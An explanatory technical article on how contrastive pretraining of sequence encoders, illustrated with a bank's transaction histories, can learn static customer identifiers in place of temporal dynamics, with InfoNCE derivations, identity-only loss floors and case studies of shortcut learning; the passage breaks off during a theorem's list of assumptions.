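# Shortcut learning in contrastive pretraining on sequences: when static entity identifiers replace the temporal signal

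## How contrastive pretraining on sequences works

Contrastive pretraining trains a model on unlabelled data by having it pick the true match for an item from a set of candidates. For example, a bank might train a model on years of its customers' transactions. The model sees part of one customer's history and must pick the true continuation from 256 candidates, 255 of which belong to other customers. The bank hopes the model can only do this well by learning how income and spending develop, for instance that an overdraft often follows a missed salary payment.

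If the input includes a field such as the customer's branch or birth year, the model can rule out most of the wrong candidates by checking whether that field matches. Training then puts little pressure on it to learn how transactions follow one another. *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (Butvinik, Marcus and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a fraud-detection model.

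Banks pretrain because they have few labels and many customer histories. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a payments model at Ant International. For one digital-wallet business, there were 732 training examples of recorded fraud or chargeback, against a pool of 24.5 million unlabelled histories. Contrastive training is one way to use such a pool, but there are others. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov et al., 2026), from the fintech company Revolut, hides parts of customers' events and trains a model to fill them in. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) trains a model to predict a customer's next event. Unlike these methods, contrastive training usually requires the model to tell one customer's future from another's.

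### Encoders, anchors and candidates

An *entity* is whatever a sequence belongs to, such as a customer in the bank's case, or a patient, a speaker or a video elsewhere. A *window* is a stretch of consecutive events from one entity's sequence, such as a week of card payments. The *encoder* is the neural network that turns a window into a *representation* (also called an embedding), a list of a few dozen to a few thousand numbers. After pretraining, the bank keeps the encoder and feeds its representations to other models that predict fraud or default.

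The window in hand is the *anchor*, its true match is the *positive*, and the wrong candidates are the *negatives*. Developers rarely go looking for negatives. A network processes its training data in batches, and the cheapest negatives are the other sequences in the same batch, because the encoder has already computed representations for them. With a batch of 256 histories, each anchor gets its own positive and 255 negatives at almost no extra cost. A random batch from a large customer base will seldom contain the same customer twice, so the negatives come from other customers by default, whether or not anyone decided that they should. (Identity is not the only giveaway in such a batch: on payment histories, as Han and colleagues point out, the sheer level of activity can be one too.)

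### Contrastive predictive coding

The bank example uses contrastive predictive coding (CPC). *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on speech, images, text and game-playing agents. Suppose the bank cuts a customer's history into weekly windows $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$. CPC then goes through four steps.

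1. **Encode the windows.** The encoder $g_{\text{enc}}$ turns each window $x_t$ into a representation $z_t$.
2. **Summarise the past.** A second network, $g_{\text{ar}}$, reads the representations in order up to week $t$ and compresses them into a single vector $c_t$, the context.
3. **Predict a future representation.** To look $k$ weeks ahead, the model multiplies the context by a matrix $W_k$. The product $W_k c_t$ is its guess at $z_{t+k}$. Each distance $k$ has a matrix of its own.
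4. **Score the candidates.** The encoder also turns every candidate window $x_j$ into a representation $z_j$. The candidate's score is the dot product of that representation with the guess, $s_j = z_j^{\top} W_k c_t$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way.

Training adjusts both networks and all the matrices together so that the true continuation scores higher than the rest. In the speech experiments, the encoder converted the raw waveform into one vector for every 10 milliseconds of sound. The context was a vector of 256 numbers, and the model predicted up to 12 steps, or 120 milliseconds, ahead.

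Contrastive pretraining predicts a representation rather than the transactions themselves. A model that had to generate next week's payments in full would use much of its capacity on exact amounts and timestamps. Van den Oord and colleagues note that an image may hold thousands of bits of information, while its label, one of 1,024 categories, holds only 10. A contrastive model only has to pick the correct candidate from a set, so it doesn't have to model all that detail. But the encoder can also drop any other information it doesn't need for this task, including information the bank wants.

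### The InfoNCE loss

The training signal is a formula called InfoNCE, short for information noise-contrastive estimation:

$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(s_{+})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_j)}\right]$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of candidate $j$ from step 4, $s_{+}$ is the score of the positive, and the sum runs over all $N$ candidates, including the positive. The exponential function turns every score into a positive number. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over anchors and their candidate sets, and the logarithm is natural. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true continuation, so InfoNCE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier with $N$ classes, where the correct class is the true continuation.

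An example with four candidates and invented scores:

| Candidate | Score $s_j$ | $\exp(s_j)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true continuation) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The exponentials add up to 11.48, and A's share of them is 0.64, so the loss for this anchor is −log 0.64, or about 0.44. A model that cannot distinguish the candidates would give all four the same score, so each would have a probability of one quarter and the loss would be log 4, about 1.39. If further training raises A's score to 5 and leaves the others unchanged, A's probability rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03. If C had been the true continuation, the loss from the scores in the table would have been 2.44, well above the 1.39 from equal scores. With 256 candidates, equal scores give a loss of log 256, about 5.55.

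The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in the table doesn't change the probabilities. Anything all the candidates share therefore cancels out, and a feature can lower the loss only if it differs between the positive and at least some of the negatives.

Other papers write the loss slightly differently. Many replace the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by a constant $\tau$ called the temperature, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) does. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so dividing by 0.2, the temperature Han and colleagues chose, gives scores between −5 and 5. Some papers count only the negatives, so the $M$ negative samples in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) correspond to $N = M + 1$ here.

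What would a perfect model's scores look like? Van den Oord and colleagues show that, at the optimum, $\exp(s_j)$ is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x_j \mid c_t)}{p(x_j)}$$

that is, to how probable the candidate window is after this particular past, divided by how probable it is in general. Say that 2% of all customer-weeks contain an overdraft, but 30% of the weeks that follow a missed salary do. For a customer whose salary has just failed to arrive, a week with an overdraft then has a ratio of 15, at least if nothing else in the week matters. The best score does not depend on the number of negatives. Nor does the ratio depend on the reason why a future fits a past, so a matching birth year raises it just as a missed salary does.

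### Entropy, mutual information and the bound

InfoNCE can also be interpreted in terms of information. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) shows that the entropy of $k$ equally likely outcomes is log $k$. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so 256 equally likely candidates have 8 bits of entropy. If some of the $k$ outcomes are more likely than others, the entropy is lower than log $k$.

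*Mutual information* is the amount by which one observation reduces the uncertainty about another. For example, a customer's spending next month has 3 bits of uncertainty if it is equally likely to fall into any of eight bands. If knowing the customer's past spending always narrows this to two equally likely bands, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information between past and future spending is 2 bits. If past spending doesn't help predict future spending, the mutual information is zero.

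Van den Oord and colleagues connect this quantity to the loss with an inequality:

$$I(c_t;\, x_{t+k}) \;\ge\; \log N - \mathcal{L}_N$$

The left side is the mutual information between the context and the future window. The right side is the loss of a model that guesses at random minus the loss of the trained model. If the bank's model reaches an average loss of 1.5 with 256 candidates, the right side is 5.55 − 1.5 = 4.05 nats, or about 5.8 bits, so the context must share at least that much information with the future window. Lowering the loss raises this minimum, which is why CPC is commonly described as a method that maximises mutual information.

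Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the right-hand side can never exceed log $N$, or 8 bits for the bank, even when the true mutual information is higher. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger result that the right-hand side stays below the true value for any finite number of candidates. When the true value is 2 bits, it reaches at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. They conclude that nobody should read it as an estimate of mutual information, but this argument needs only a lower bound.

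The proof of the inequality also assumes that the developer draws the negatives independently from the overall distribution of windows. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that without this assumption, the right-hand side is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true mutual information. A bank that picks its negatives differently can still train on InfoNCE, but the inequality may not hold. In every case, a bit of information about which customer a window belongs to counts as much as a bit about what that customer will do next.

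### Frozen encoders and probes

A low loss shows that the model can pick the positive, but not which features it uses to do so. To investigate this, researchers usually freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on labelled examples with the representations as its only input. If a simple probe can predict from a representation whether a customer will stop using the account, then the representation holds that information in an accessible form. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, keep their probes weak so that a good result reflects the representation rather than how much the probe can learn by itself.

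Banks use the same arrangement because it lets one set of stored representations serve many purposes. Burakov fitted ten logistic regressions on a single set of frozen customer embeddings to predict product purchases, first-time transactions and customer churn. The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder itself on the labels. Fine-tuning often gives better predictions, but it makes it harder to judge what pretraining achieved because it changes the encoder.

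Van den Oord and colleagues trained linear probes on CPC's frozen speech representations, one to identify which of 41 phones (the individual sounds of speech) was being spoken and another to identify which of 251 speakers was talking. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probes on an untrained copy of the network, and trained another copy end to end on the labels.

| Task | Untrained network | CPC with linear probe | Fully supervised |
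|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (41 classes) | 27.6% | 64.6% | 74.6% |
| Speaker (251 classes) | 1.87% | 97.4% | 98.5% |

The representation held information about both speakers and phones, but not equally. A linear probe identified speakers almost as accurately as a network trained only for that task, but it was ten points less accurate on phones than a network trained only for phones. Part of the gap was due to the probe's linearity, since adding one hidden layer raised phone accuracy to 72.5%. A weak result from a linear probe can therefore mean either that the information is missing or that it is encoded in a form a linear probe cannot read. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other weaknesses of the method, which remains standard.

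### Slow features

CPC was designed to learn "slow features", meaning information shared by past and future that persists over many time steps. Examples include phonemes and intonation in speech, objects in images and the story line of a book. The term comes from Wiskott and Sejnowski, who in 2002 made slowness a principle of learning. The reasoning is plausible, since neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other in trivial ways, and a model that predicts only the next instant can rely on this smoothness. Further ahead, the trivial resemblance fades and the model has to rely on features that last.

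The speech experiments partly support this. When van den Oord and colleagues had the model predict only 2 steps ahead, the probe's phone accuracy was 28.5%, hardly better than on the untrained network. Accuracy rose to 57.6% with 4 steps and 64.6% with 12, then fell slightly to 63.8% with 16.

But the aim sets no limit on how slow a feature may be. A phoneme lasts a fraction of a second, while the speaker's voice stays much the same for the whole recording. The bank wants its model to detect a debt that builds up over a year, but a birth year is even slower because it never changes. Gulati and Nemenman study encoders that represent whose trajectory they are given but lose the motion, and they trace this failure to the preference for slow features. On their reading, an objective that compares across trajectories works as its designers intended when it favors the slowest feature available.

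## What counts as a shortcut, and when an entity identifier is one

An encoder that recognises customers but misses how their finances change fails if a bank wants to predict defaults, but does well if the bank wants to know whether two accounts belong to the same person. Calling identity a shortcut therefore requires specifying the model's intended use as well as measuring what it has learned.

### The definition

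Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of real use. They sort the rules a network might learn by the data on which each rule works:

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data from the same source | Systematically different data |
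|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended solution | works | works | works |

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features distinguish the two: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A standard fully connected network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

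Shape and position fit the training pictures equally well. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually agree on it. If someone wanted to sort pictures by where the object sits, position would be the right rule, and a network that relied on shape would be taking the shortcut.

Their definition concerns a single task, but pretraining involves both the contrastive task and the task the bank later uses the representations for. Here, a shortcut is a feature that solves the first but not the second. Suppose the bank's encoder identifies continuations by matching birth years. New customers have birth years too, so the contrastive loss on a million of them will be just as low as in training. The failure appears only when the bank uses the representations to predict something that changes within a customer's history.

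### Two measured cases from supervised learning

Some of the clearest evidence that networks take shortcuts comes from models trained on labels. Researchers could hide the information a model was supposed to use and test how well the model performed without it.

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied texts,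 the same method reached about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

The workers' writing habits revealed the answers. Many wrote contradictions by adding "nobody" or "never". For implied sentences they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for undecided ones they invented a purpose or a cause, which made those sentences longer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test with a neural network on ten datasets. The network did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of them, but learned nothing beyond that answer on the other four, so the giveaways belong to particular datasets and not to language inference itself. Poliak and colleagues concede that a model without the premise might be using real knowledge of the world, which could count as understanding language, though not as inference. *Hypothesis-only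 Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of giveaway in sentences written by language models.

A classifier that succeeds without the premise proves that a shortcut exists, but not that models given both sentences use it. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three full models they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. It evidently relied on the shortcut a good deal, but 72.7% is too high for a model that ignored the premise. Most real cases are probably similar, with models relying partly on the shortcut.

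The second case is closer to the bank's because the shortcut is a static attribute. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained a model on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, then measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 for guessing).

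| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not in the training data) | 0.815 |

The first figure is inflated because one hospital has much more pneumonia than the other. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reaches an AUC of 0.861. That rule can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, so the AUC drops when it is measured within one hospital. Indiana's 0.815 is no worse than the single-hospital figures, so the extra performance that came from mixing the two hospitals failed to transfer.

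Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to tell which hospital an image came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the link between hospital and disease. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and only 0.641 on Indiana. The Indiana set had just 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain,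 but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be chance.

### Shortcuts in current models

Larger models and pretraining have not removed the problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten encoders for microscope images of tissue. Such encoders are now mostly pretrained without labels. They computed representations for 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. A logistic regression on the representations from one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

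They also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its centre. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1 (1.2). This affected diagnoses. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 assigned a patch to the wrong cancer type, the closest patch of that wrong type came from the same centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of 20 such models was fully robust to the centre.

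The hypothesis-only result has a counterpart in visual question answering. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat all the frontier models and the radiologists on the benchmark's held-out test set.

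Lucky guesses inflate blind scores. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 2,190 of 4,751 visual questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. With five models trying, some of those answers will be luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a newer benchmark on which a blind model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, and only 4 on all three. So it is possible to build a test that models can't solve from text alone.

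Blind scores also don't measure what a model does when it has the image. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines how models reach their answers. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct on hard science problems came from invalid methods such as guessing or numerical search.

### Leakage, collapse, memorisation and correlation

Several other faults get confused with shortcuts, and they need different remedies.

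Data leakage means that the training or test data contain information the model won't have in use. Suppose the bank's records include the date on which staff blocked a card. Staff enter this date after a fraud, so a fraud model trained on complete records will do very well in testing but fail on live payments, where the field is still empty. A customer's branch is available in live data, so an encoder that relies on it is using a shortcut without any leak. This kind of leak doesn't explain the hospital result either. Zech and colleagues kept all of each Mount Sinai and NIH patient's images in either the training data or the test data, so the network could not score well by recognising patients.

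Representation collapse is nearly the opposite of an identity shortcut. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) describes it as a trivial solution that leads to uninformative representations. In the extreme case, the bank's encoder gives every window of every customer the same vector, so all candidates get the same score and the loss stays at chance level. An encoder that has learned birth years and branches has a low loss and vectors that differ widely between customers, so checks for collapse don't detect the shortcut.

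A model memorises when it stores particular training examples. The bank's model might have seen one customer's March payments next to that customer's April rent increase so often that it can match the two without having learned anything general. Memorised pairs don't help with new customers, so testing on new customers exposes memorisation. The same test doesn't reveal whether the model is matching birth years, because that works equally well on new customers.

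Every useful predictor correlates with what it predicts, so correlation alone is not a fault. If customers who withdraw cash on credit default more often, at every branch and year after year, a default model should use that fact whatever the cause. A correlation that holds everywhere but doesn't serve the model's purpose is harder to judge. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that could learn to detect a collapsed lung from the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. The network might do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones it is meant to find. A bank's model that predicts default from payments to a debt collector has the same fault. Testing at more hospitals or branches would not reveal it, so someone has to ask what the prediction is for.

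### Tasks that need identity

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker, so identity is what the model needs to learn. In the methods that Lepage and Dehak review, the anchor and the positive are two segments of the same recording, the negatives usually come from other recordings, and training brings the vectors of the anchor and the positive closer together. This pretraining task is so similar to verification that developers can compare the resulting vectors directly, without fine-tuning.

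Even so, speaker verification has its own static shortcut. Like the voice, the microphone, room and compression format stay constant within a recording and differ between recordings, so an encoder could match segments by the sound of the room and learn little about the voice. Developers therefore add background noise and reverberation to the segments to make the voice the more reliable clue. A bank that wanted to recognise customers might face the same problem if, for example, a branch recorded its payments in a distinctive format.

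*CoLES* (Contrastive Learning for Event Sequences; Babaev, Ovsov and colleagues, 2020) applies much the same idea to bank customers. It cuts random slices of consecutive events out of each customer's history. Two slices from the same customer form a positive pair, and two from different customers form a negative pair. Training pulls the vectors of a positive pair together and pushes those of a negative pair away from each other until they are a set distance apart. In one experiment, a batch held 64 customers with five slices each.

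CPC is trained to predict the future from the past, but the CoLES loss doesn't depend on which slice came first, so it rewards whatever the slices have in common. This is deliberate. *Event sequence metric learning* (Babaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the work, states the aim as keeping embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart, and mentions speaker verification as a precedent. *Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models* (2024) also observes that CoLES tends to represent the global properties of a sequence.

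Babaev and colleagues used public transaction data to train the same kind of classifier on several sets of features. The classifiers predicted either a customer's age group or whether the customer would leave (churn).

| Features | Age group (accuracy) | Churn (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted statistics | 0.631 | 0.825 |
| CPC | 0.594 | 0.802 |
| Order prediction | 0.493 | 0.782 |
| CoLES | 0.638 | 0.843 |

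Paparrizos, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, independently reproduced CoLES's results on both datasets.

The order-prediction encoder learned to decide whether two neighbouring pieces of a history were in the right order or swapped. Both pieces came from the same customer, so recognising the customer didn't help. This encoder did worst at predicting both age group and churn. The age group result makes sense, because age group is close to a static attribute. The churn result is harder to explain, since leaving is a change. But some customers may have used their accounts rarely and irregularly from the start, and their general habits would then be enough to mark them as likely to leave.

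CoLES was less consistent inside the financial company where Babaev and colleagues deployed it. Its AUC for deciding whether two companies belong to the same holding was 0.97, against 0.92 for the existing hand-crafted features. For detecting fraudulent transfers between companies, it scored 0.84 against 0.82. It did clearly worse than the existing features on churn among retail customers, 0.65 against 0.74, though combining the two raised the score to 0.76. An encoder that is better at identifying entities than at predicting changes in their behavior would produce roughly this pattern. The figures don't establish that explanation, however, because the hand-crafted features were also much better for some tasks than for others. Babaev and colleagues note that good features are harder to design for companies than for individuals.

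Identifying information can be useful to a bank for detecting fraud. For example, a customer might buy a bus ticket every weekday and groceries on Saturdays, and never spend more than €150 at once. Those habits could identify the customer among thousands, but they also make a €1,900 payment for electronics at three in the morning look suspicious, when it would be routine for somebody else. If an encoder discarded everything identifying, the fraud model would have nothing to compare the payment with. If it kept only the habits, the customer's vector would be almost the same before and after a theft, so the vector has to capture both the habits and the departure from them.

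### A criterion

These cases suggest a rule that a bank can apply: identity is a shortcut when the intended use requires information about how an entity changes over time and the representation lacks that information.

An entity identifier is a shortcut only if the task depends on change within an entity and the encoder represents identity in place of that change. Speaker verification and age-group prediction don't need within-entity change, so an encoder that represents only identity is adequate for them. Fraud detection does need it, but an encoder that represents both a customer's habits and the latest departure from them has not taken a shortcut, even if a probe can easily identify the customer. High accuracy at recognising entities is therefore not enough to show that an encoder has learned a shortcut.

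CPC's speech representations are an intermediate case. Linear probes by van den Oord and colleagues predict the speaker from them far more accurately than the phone. That is a weakness for transcription, which depends on the phones, but the representations still encode the phones as well as the speaker. "Lacks" is therefore a matter of degree, and how much information about change a representation needs depends on what the bank will use it for.

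The bank also has to show that the change was in the data. For speech, this was clear because the network trained directly on phone labels beat the linear probe. If neither the bank's encoder nor a network trained directly on the labels can predict missed loan payments, the transactions may not contain the warning signs, in which case removing all identity information would not help.

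## How identity alone can solve the contrastive task

Suppose the bank's transactions contain early signs of default. Contrastive training puts little pressure on the encoder to learn them if it can solve most of the task by recognising customers. A short calculation shows that a handful of static fields in the input is enough to solve almost all of the task this way.

### Two kinds of shared information

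We split each window into two parts, $X = (C, F)$. The first part, $C$, contains whatever stays constant within a customer's history, such as branch and birth year. The second, $F$, contains whatever changes, such as payments. The positive is a later window from the same customer, so $X^+ = (C, F^+)$, with the same $C$ but a new changing part. We assume that $C$ is discrete and can be determined from every window.

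The chain rule for mutual information first counts what the anchor reveals about $C$, and then what it adds about $F^+$:

$$I(X; X^+) = I(X; C) + I(X; F^+ \mid C)$$

The first term is the entropy of $C$ minus the uncertainty about $C$ that remains for someone who has seen $X$. Since $X$ contains $C$, no uncertainty remains and the term equals $H(C)$. The second term takes $C$ as given, so the only part of $X$ that can still help to predict $F^+$ is $F$. Therefore

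$$I(X; X^+) = H(C) + I(F; F^+ \mid C)$$

$H(C)$ is information about which customer a window comes from. $I(F; F^+ \mid C)$ is information about dynamics, meaning how much a customer's present activity helps predict later activity once the static attributes are known.

If a bank has a million equally active customers and their static fields together uniquely identify each one, $H(C)$ is about 20 bits. In the earlier example of spending bands, dynamics add 2 bits. With 256 candidates, the InfoNCE bound cannot exceed 8 bits, which is less than the information in identity alone.

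Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, use the same split to explain a failure in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to target squares. The player and the boxes move during a game, while the walls stay fixed and differ only between games. When the negatives came from other games, an encoder could pick the positive with "nearly perfect accuracy" by comparing wall layouts. In a plot of the learned representations, each maze formed its own tight cluster. Ziarko and colleagues then derive an objective that targets only the second term, which requires negatives with the same walls.

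The second term, $I(F; F^+ \mid C)$, measures dynamics alone only if $C$ includes every static trait. For example, a customer's habit of never spending more than €150 is as constant as a birth year, but it can be observed only in the payments. If $C$ contains just the branch, the habit counts towards the second term even though it doesn't reflect change. The split also assumes discrete values. For a continuous identifier, such as an exact location, the first term would be infinite in theory, and very large in practice, where a computer rounds the location.

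### The identity-only floor

Now consider a model that uses $C$ and ignores $F$. Suppose that $m$ of an anchor's negatives share its value of $C$. The model can push the scores of all the other negatives as low as it likes. It can't distinguish the positive from the $m$ matching negatives, however, so the best it can do is guess among $1 + m$ candidates. The true continuation gets a probability of $1/(1+m)$, and the loss for this anchor is $\log(1+m)$. Averaged over anchors, this gives

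$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + m)\right]$$

which is the *identity-only floor*, the lowest loss a model can reach if it uses nothing but identity.

If $C$ has $K$ equally common values and the bank draws negatives at random, each negative matches the anchor with probability $1/K$, and $m$ follows a binomial distribution. With 256 candidates, and therefore 255 negatives, the floor in nats is:

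| What the model can read | Matching negatives, on average | Identity-only floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 255 | 5.55 |
| One attribute with 16 values | 15.9 | 2.80 |
| One attribute with 256 values | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| A combination with 10,000 values | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| A unique identifier | 0 | 0 |

A single attribute with 16 values removes half of the chance loss, and one with 256 values removes 90% of it.

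The loss can get close to zero even if the bank never gives the model an account number. Suppose the input includes four fields that seem harmless: region, age band, occupation group and year of joining. Each has ten equally common values, independent of the others. The lowest loss the model can reach from these fields alone is 3.26 with one field, 1.16 with two, 0.17 with three and 0.02 with all four. The four fields define only 10,000 groups, so in a bank with a million customers each group has about 100 members. The loss is still near zero because a random set of 255 negatives rarely includes another member of the anchor's group.

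Real fields separate customers less efficiently. Older customers tend to have joined earlier, so the fields overlap and produce fewer distinct groups than multiplying their numbers of values would give. Some values are also more common than others. If half of all customers share one value of the 256-value attribute and the rest are divided equally among the other 255, the floor rises from 0.57 to 2.58, because customers with the common value each face about 128 matching negatives. In general, identity lowers the loss from $\log N$ by exactly the average entropy of $C$ among the $N$ candidates. For a given number of values, that entropy is highest when all are equally common.

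The same quantity appears in the theory of contrastive learning for classification, where it is a nuisance. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every example belongs to a hidden class and that a positive pair is two independent draws from one class. A class collision occurs when a negative belongs to the anchor's class. The paper shows that with a single negative, the loss in bits can't fall below the probability of a collision. This agrees with the formula above, since a collision leaves two candidates to guess between and so contributes $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. For more negatives, *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2021) derives a lower bound on InfoNCE that contains the term $\mathbb{E}[\ln(\text{Col}+1)]$, where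 $\text{Col}$ is the number of collisions. With ten classes and 32 negatives, about 97% of anchors have at least one collision.

Those papers are about learning the class itself, so a collision is harmful because it makes the model separate two pictures of dogs. For the bank, collisions help, because matching negatives are the only ones that a model can't reject by identity and therefore push it to use dynamics.

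### What remains for dynamics

A low floor does not mean that the best possible model ignores dynamics. The optimal score depends on the probability ratio that van den Oord and colleagues derived. For a candidate $x_j = (c_j, f_j)$ and an anchor $x = (c, f)$, this ratio is zero if $c_j \neq c$. If the identities match, it is

$$\frac{p(x_j \mid x)}{p(x_j)} = \frac{1}{p(c)} \cdot \frac{p(f_j \mid f, c)}{p(f_j \mid c)}$$

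The first factor is the same for every matching candidate, so it cancels out among them. The second ranks them by how well their activity follows from the anchor's. A model at the exact optimum therefore uses identity to discard most candidates and dynamics to choose among the rest.

But the loss can't fall below zero, so once a model has reached the floor, it can lower its loss by at most the floor's value by learning dynamics. With the four fields, that is 0.02 nats, compared with a starting loss of 5.55. The reduction also can't exceed $I(F; F^+ \mid C)$, so even a high floor leaves little to gain if the future is hard to predict.

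The remainder is also spread unevenly over the anchors. *Investigating the Role of Negatives* gives $1 - (1 - 1/K)^k$ as the probability of at least one collision with $k$ negatives and $K$ equally common classes.

The formula in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) implies that 63% of anchors have a negative with the same value of $C$ when $C$ has 256 values, but only 2.5% do when it has 10,000. For the other 97.5%, identity alone distinguishes the positive from every negative, so encoding dynamics cannot lower the loss further.

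Larger batches help if the attribute is coarse. With 4,096 candidates instead of 256, the floor rises from 2.80 to 5.55 for 16 values, from 0.57 to 2.80 for 256 values, and from 0.02 to 0.26 for the four fields combined. But to keep the number of matches constant, the bank has to double the batch for every extra bit of identity. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) found the same exponential growth in the required batch size when they trained networks on images containing only random bits. By their estimate, 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion. If the identifier is unique and all the negatives come from other customers, $m$ is always zero, so no batch size helps.

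The floor limits how much a model can gain from dynamics, but it doesn't determine what a real network learns. *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath, 2022) studies the extreme case with no dynamics to learn, where the two members of a positive pair are independent given the class and the classes don't overlap. The paper proves that the best encoder maps every member of a class to the same vector. If the classes are equally common, it also spaces these vectors evenly, however many negatives there are.

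To test this, Awasthi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, using two random pictures from the same class as each positive pair. The classes ended up almost evenly spaced, as predicted. Within a class, however, a typical picture's vector still pointed about 42 degrees away from the class average, where the theory predicts zero. So an encoder can retain differences that its training objective does not reward, and a bank's encoder might likewise retain some dynamics.

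### The content-and-style theorem

The floor concerns the loss. A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, concerns the representation itself. They consider pairs of views, such as two altered copies of one photograph. Hidden variables generate each view, and they fall into two blocks: *content*, which is identical in both views, and *style*, which may differ. The theorem assumes that:

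- every style variable has some chance of changing between the views, and its new value has a smooth probability density around the old one;
- the function that turns hidden variables into observations is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an observation loses nothing;
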